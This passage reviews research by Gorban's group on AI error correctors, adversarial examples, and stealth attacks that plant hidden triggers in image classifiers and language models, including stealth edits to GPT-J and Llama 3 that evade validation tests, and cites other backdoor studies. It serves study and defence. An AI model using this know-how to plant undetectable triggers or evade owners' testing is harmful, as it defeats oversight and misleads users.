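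The group tested the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery, with a network that had to assign each fragment to one of five vessel forms. There were few photographs of some forms, and the network identified only about 370 of the 887 test fragments (42%) correctly. The corrector accepted 157 of the network's answers, of which 108 (69%) were right. It stopped about nine in ten of the errors but also rejected about seven in ten of the correct answers. An archaeologist would still have to examine the 730 fragments whose answers were rejected.

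For two of the forms, the corrector let through more errors than the theoretical limit. It accepted 7 of 12 (58%) for one form, where the limit was 39%, and 11 of 15 (73%) for the other, where it was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers. Chance easily explains 7 out of 12, but if the true rate were 46%, 11 or more out of 15 would occur only about 3% of the time. Another possible cause is that the group had too few labelled photographs and used the same ones to choose the scoring rule and set the threshold. The theorem requires the owner to choose the rule without using the data that set the threshold.

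The guarantee also assumes that future errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Gorban himself had argued in the 2021 paper that real-life data do not meet this assumption. The journal version, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), partly addresses the problem with bounds that can allow for classes becoming more or less common over time. If the inputs within a class change, the owner has to update the corrector, but this takes little computation. The group also applied the method to the responses of large language models.

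### Systems that correct one another

A change in the inputs can also put an existing boundary in the wrong place. For such cases, Gorban and colleagues proposed domain adaptation PCA, a form of principal component analysis for data that differ from the training data. It belongs to a family of methods that use labelled examples to guide the analysis of unlabelled ones. The group thought these simple methods could also help simplify large neural networks.

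Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a more ambitious plan in which communities of AI systems would improve one another. A "teacher" system and a "student" system label the same inputs, which can be real or randomly generated. Where they disagree, or where the student's confidence is low, the student receives a corrector. *RD SBER Korrektsiya oshibok sistem II* (2024), a Russian-language document from Lobachevsky University, illustrates this transfer of skills with an experiment on pedestrian detection.

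Comparing two AI systems cannot reveal an error they share, and a student system can learn its teacher's mistakes. The 2018 plan therefore includes an "ultimate auditor", which may be a qualified person, a special AI system or the real consequences of the decisions. Gorban and his co-authors wanted as little human participation as possible, so errors would often be found by another AI system, which would have errors of its own, or only after a wrong decision had done harm.

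## Why a system that passes its tests can still fail

Owners usually decide whether to trust an AI system by checking its outputs on a validation set, a collection of inputs that they keep secret. A system can pass this check and still fail later, either because the test inputs didn't expose a weakness or because somebody has tampered with the system. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that the system misclassifies it. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the system learns the wrong behaviour. A stealth attack changes the finished system rather than the training data, so that the system gives the attacker's chosen answer to one input, the trigger. Gorban and his colleagues studied adversarial examples and stealth attacks, and found that high dimension contributes to both.

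### Small changes to the input

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proved a condition under which adversarial examples become likely. Suppose a system gives the label "cat" to all the points in some region of its latent space, and a ball of radius r encloses that region. Suppose also that every point on the ball's surface is within a distance Δ of a point with a different label. Finally, the density of cats in the ball must never exceed C times the density of an even spread, which is a local form of SmAC. If a fraction ν of all cats falls in the region, then a change of at most ε + Δ can alter the label of a random cat with probability at least

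ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ.

The proof relies on most points in the ball lying near its surface, and therefore close to another label. If the cats fill the ball evenly and ε is 5% of the radius, the probability is at least 64% in 20 dimensions and 99.4% in 100. If the density can reach 1,000 times that of an even spread, the formula gives no guarantee below 135 dimensions, but it guarantees at least 96% in 200 dimensions.

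This result may not apply to a system whose classes form dense clumps or one that uses few dimensions to decide. The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that another label lies close to the ball on every side. A small change to a feature vector may not match any small change in a photograph. Only experiments can show how vulnerable trained networks are.

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart in three collections of small images. They also used two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they looked for a small, deliberately chosen change that would alter the network's answer. Where they found one, they then tried 2,000 random changes, up to several times as large, and counted the image as failing if even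 one altered the answer.

| Images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to a small chosen change | Of these, failed under noise up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 70.8% | 94.2% | not computed | 2.5% |
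| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 66.5% | 97.1% | not computed | 1.4% |

A simple model shows how a classifier can be accurate and fragile yet appear stable. The model has two balls of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, one for each class, with centres 0.1 apart. In three dimensions the balls would share more than 90% of their volume, but in 10,000 they share less than a millionth. Along the line between the centres, points typically lie only about 0.01 from the centre of their own class, so a flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies nearly every point correctly. But nearly every point is also only about 0.05 from the boundary, and a slightly larger change in the right direction moves it across. Random noise of length 1 is twenty times as large, but because its direction is random, it typically moves a point only about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary.

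Sutton and colleagues proved that if a boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, one random change drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and δ ten times ε, this limit is about one in ten million. Even 2,000 attempts should almost never succeed, yet at least one did for about 41% of the vulnerable images. The boundaries of real networks must be more curved than the model assumes, or closer to the images than the search for small changes found. Chosen changes are still more effective than random ones, but by much less than the flat model predicts.

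In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise during training hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability and made them much less accurate. The group also constructed a case in which the gap disappears because typical points lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows. Random noise then has a fair chance of exposing the weakness. So a small margin between the data and the boundary is enough to keep random testing from revealing a weakness.

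### A perfect score on the validation set

A perfect score does not show that a network is stable. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* for a large family of artificial tasks with two classes separated by a minimum distance. The result covers networks with at least two layers, at least twice as many neurons in the first layer as inputs, and a hard yes-or-no threshold at the end. For 1,000 training and validation points in total, the theorem shows that there is such a network that classifies every point correctly, but with 99% probability, tiny changes can alter its answer on at least 450 of them.

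Almost any small random change to those 450 points causes the network to misclassify them, so an owner would notice the problem by adding noise to the test data, but not from the training score. Another network of the same design also classifies everything correctly and withstands all changes of that size, and the two networks' weights can be almost identical. A training method based only on errors on the data does not favor the stable network. Keeping the weights small, a common precaution, does not help either.

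The theorem also covers a network that is stable at every training and validation point but unstable at a future one, with a probability proportional to 1/2ⁿ. The number of tests the owner would need to find such a failure grows exponentially with the dimension. Ordinary users would rarely encounter one by accident, so these failures matter most when a system is used on an enormous scale or where even one failure is unacceptable.

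Bastounis and colleagues built these tasks for their proof, with much of the data lying exactly on the unstable network's boundary. They proved that an unstable network with a perfect score exists, but not that training is likely to find it. The proof does not cover networks with classical S-shaped neurons. It shows that a perfect score does not guarantee stability, but it gives no estimate of how often real systems are unstable.

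### Stealth attacks

Someone who can alter the system does not need to find a weakness that is already there. In the 2020 paper, Tyukin and colleagues defined a successful stealth attack by two conditions:

- On every input in the validation set, the altered system's output differs from the original output by no more than a small tolerance.
- On the trigger, the output differs by at least a chosen amount, large enough to change the decision.

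Neither condition depends on whether the original answers were right. The tolerance can be zero with a ReLU, a common kind of neuron that outputs exactly zero below its threshold, so the owner sees exactly the same test results as before.

The attacker in this paper has not seen the validation set and may change only one element of the network. If the trigger's feature vector is a random point in an n-dimensional ball that also contains the feature vectors of the M validation inputs, the chance that the tests detect the attack is at most about M/2ⁿ. This is the one-point separation theorem again, with a hyperplane separating the trigger from all the tests. For a million tests, the limit is about 0.1% in 30 dimensions but about 95% in 20, which gives the attacker almost no guarantee. Even then the owner may not be safe, because the real chance of detection may be far below the limit.

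Tyukin and colleagues removed the dependence on dimension in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021, journal version 2024). In the earlier proof, the trigger could fall anywhere in the ball, even near the centre. If the trigger lies at the edge, moving the hyperplane closer to it shrinks the cap that the hyperplane cuts off and lowers the chance that the cap contains a validation input. The attacker can make that chance as close to zero as they like, even in a low dimension.

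This result assumes that the attacker can change the system and knows the size of some ball that contains the validation set's feature vectors, though Tyukin and colleagues note in the journal version that the attacker need not know the exact number of tests. The latent space must also be "reachable", meaning that some real input has a feature vector very close to the one the attacker wants. In one calculation for 200 dimensions and 2,500 tests, the guaranteed chance of success was 96% if the trigger's feature vector missed its intended position by 1%. It fell to about 10% for a miss of 5%, and there was no guarantee for a miss of 10%. If the validation inputs are also random and not too densely concentrated, a different theorem guarantees an 89% chance of success for a miss of 10%.

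The group tested the attack on two small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 secret validation images, 13 of 20 attacks succeeded. In the other seven, at least one validation image activated the planted neuron. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%. The network recorded 128 features for each image, but on average only about nine were nonzero, so the attack worked fairly often even in a low-dimensional setting.

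On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 trials when the group added a neuron and in 17 of 20 when they replaced an existing one. The theory applies directly only to added neurons. A replacement also requires a neuron that the network can do without, and such neurons were common. In the CIFAR-10 network, the group examined 128 neurons and found 85 that they could remove individually without changing any answer on the validation set.

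The MNIST triggers looked noticeably different from the digits they came from, but the CIFAR-10 triggers were hard to tell from ordinary photographs. The original MNIST network still gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as their source digits, so at least those 14 were not simply adversarial examples that the network would have misclassified anyway.

### Is the attack inevitable?

The title of the 2021 paper claims more than these experiments can support. Both networks were tiny by today's standards, and the attacker needs permission to change the system. Anyone with that access could also add a line of code that gives a false answer to one input, and the system would still pass every test that did not include that input. A stealth attack is harder to notice than that line because it consists of only a few numbers among thousands or millions, so someone who reads the program will not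 find it.

The theorem shows that no fixed set of secret tests, however the owner chooses them, can rule out such a change if the attacker can reach the right part of the latent space accurately enough. "Inevitability" is a fair word for this limit of testing, but not for the chance that somebody will attack a particular system, which depends on who has access to it.

Tyukin and colleagues recommended several defences. Narrower layers reduce the dimension of the latent space, and pruning removes redundant neurons that an attacker could replace. Owners can also make accurate triggers hard to find, although the group acknowledged that known ways of doing this don't always work. Owners can also compute a hash, a short code derived from the system's weights, and compare it with the hash of a trusted original. If somebody has changed the weights, the two hashes won't match.

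The MNIST results suggest that a lower dimension gives only partial protection. When the group confined the attack to fewer dimensions, its successes fell from 20 to 10 out of 20 trials for an added neuron, and from 17 to 8 for a replaced one. Both rates recovered fully once the group let the trigger's feature vector move further from the original image's. Narrow layers also have a drawback, because an owner's corrector relies on high dimension to single out an error.

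Hashing is the strongest of these defences against later tampering because it does not depend on dimension, but it works only if the original can be trusted. If a member of the development team plants the attack before anyone computes the first hash, the altered system will match its hash. A company that downloads a model from a stranger has the same problem. Hashing therefore has to be combined with control over who can change the weights during development.

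### Stealth edits to language models

In *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues extended the idea from pictures to text. A language model sometimes gives a false or nonsensical answer, often called a hallucination, to a particular prompt. A stealth edit changes a few of the model's weights so that it answers that prompt differently, ideally without changing its answers to other prompts. The model's owner can use this method to correct errors, but an attacker can also use it to introduce them.

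The group showed that a single measure governs both uses: the intrinsic dimension of the feature vectors, again based on how often one point fails to be separable from another. If that dimension is n for the prompts people use, the probability that a random prompt activates the edit by mistake is at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2).

One layer of the language model GPT-J had a measured n of 16.7, which limits the probability to about 0.2%. An attacker who chooses the trigger at random from a varied enough set gets a similar limit on the chance that any fixed test prompt will set off the attack, so a model that is easy to repair is also easy to attack.

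The group tested GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba 1.4B, which cover two quite different designs of language model. A correction counted as a success if the first word or word fragment of the new answer was right and the whole target answer appeared in the generated text. In the largest test, the group put 10,000 corrections into each model at once, in an extra block rather than in its existing weights. In Llama, 99.8% of the corrections worked, and in the other two models all of them did. These rates are inflated, because the group had kept only corrections for which it had already found a change that worked on its own. On other prompts of the same kind, the false activation rate was between 0.02% and 0.08%, and on text from Wikipedia it was zero.

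Editing a model's existing weights requires removing a neuron, so the group checked three edited versions of GPT-J for side effects. On a large collection of documents, the edited versions predicted text as well as the original to four decimal places. Their accuracy fell from 48.9% to 48.4% on a small science test and stayed at about 12.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. Removing the neuron without adding an edit had the same effect, so the edits themselves did no measurable harm. But MMLU-Pro offers up to ten answers per question, so GPT-J scored barely above chance and had little ability to lose. Edits worked less well in the early layers, as those layers' lower intrinsic dimension would suggest.

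A stealth edit is narrow, which suits an attacker better than an owner trying to correct an error. The group aimed to change the answer to a single prompt and did not measure whether an edit carries over to other wordings, so a user who rephrases the question may get the old error again. An attacker needs only one wording to work, and tests are less likely to detect the attack when fewer other prompts activate it. Sutton and colleagues warned that the harm could be serious if the model can run code or write to a database, and that people might mistake the attack for an ordinary hallucination.

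### Watermarks and locks

A model's owner can also plant a hidden response. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, which Gorban co-wrote with Sutton and colleagues in the last year of his life, describes how to use the same selectivity to protect models from theft. A stain is a watermark that makes the model respond unusually to a secret image, so the owner can recognise a stolen copy. A lock spoils the model's performance unless the user adds a small secret patch to the corner of each image. Both change only a few weights, so the owner can give each customer a differently marked copy without retraining.

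The group stained and locked two widely used image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two systems that locate objects in pictures. They tried 40 or 50 random stains in each of several layers, and no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the secret one. Locked models performed close to their original level once the group supplied the patch, although the results depended on where in the network they put it. They also extended the methods to a model that generates human faces and to a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier.

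The owner can calculate an upper limit on a stain's false positive rate from test data, using the same inequality the group used for its 2024 corrector. The limit is conservative and is still about 4% after 2,000 independent observations without a false positive. Because staining is easy, a thief can also add a second stain to a stolen model and claim to own it, as Sutton and colleagues themselves pointed out. The real owner would then need further evidence, such as an earlier copy without the thief's stain.

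### Evidence from other researchers

Researchers outside the group have examined both the threat and possible remedies, though not Gorban's own methods. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that edits made with ROME, an earlier method for changing facts in a language model, can be undone from the edited weights. In a test on Llama 3 with 310 edits, the restored models did as well as the edited ones on six standard language tasks. This is encouraging for owners who have no trusted original. But ROME changes the weights differently from a stealth edit, which can overwrite a neuron and destroy its old values, so the same remedy may not work.

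Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, found that changes to the weights alone could plant selective triggers in three small open language models, while general ability stayed within 1.7 points of the original. That supports the warning from Gorban's group about models from untrusted sources. However, preserving an average score is a looser standard than the group's, since an owner who compared individual answers might notice a change that hardly affects the average. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), another study of harmful changes to weights, also assumes that the attacker can alter the model before its release.
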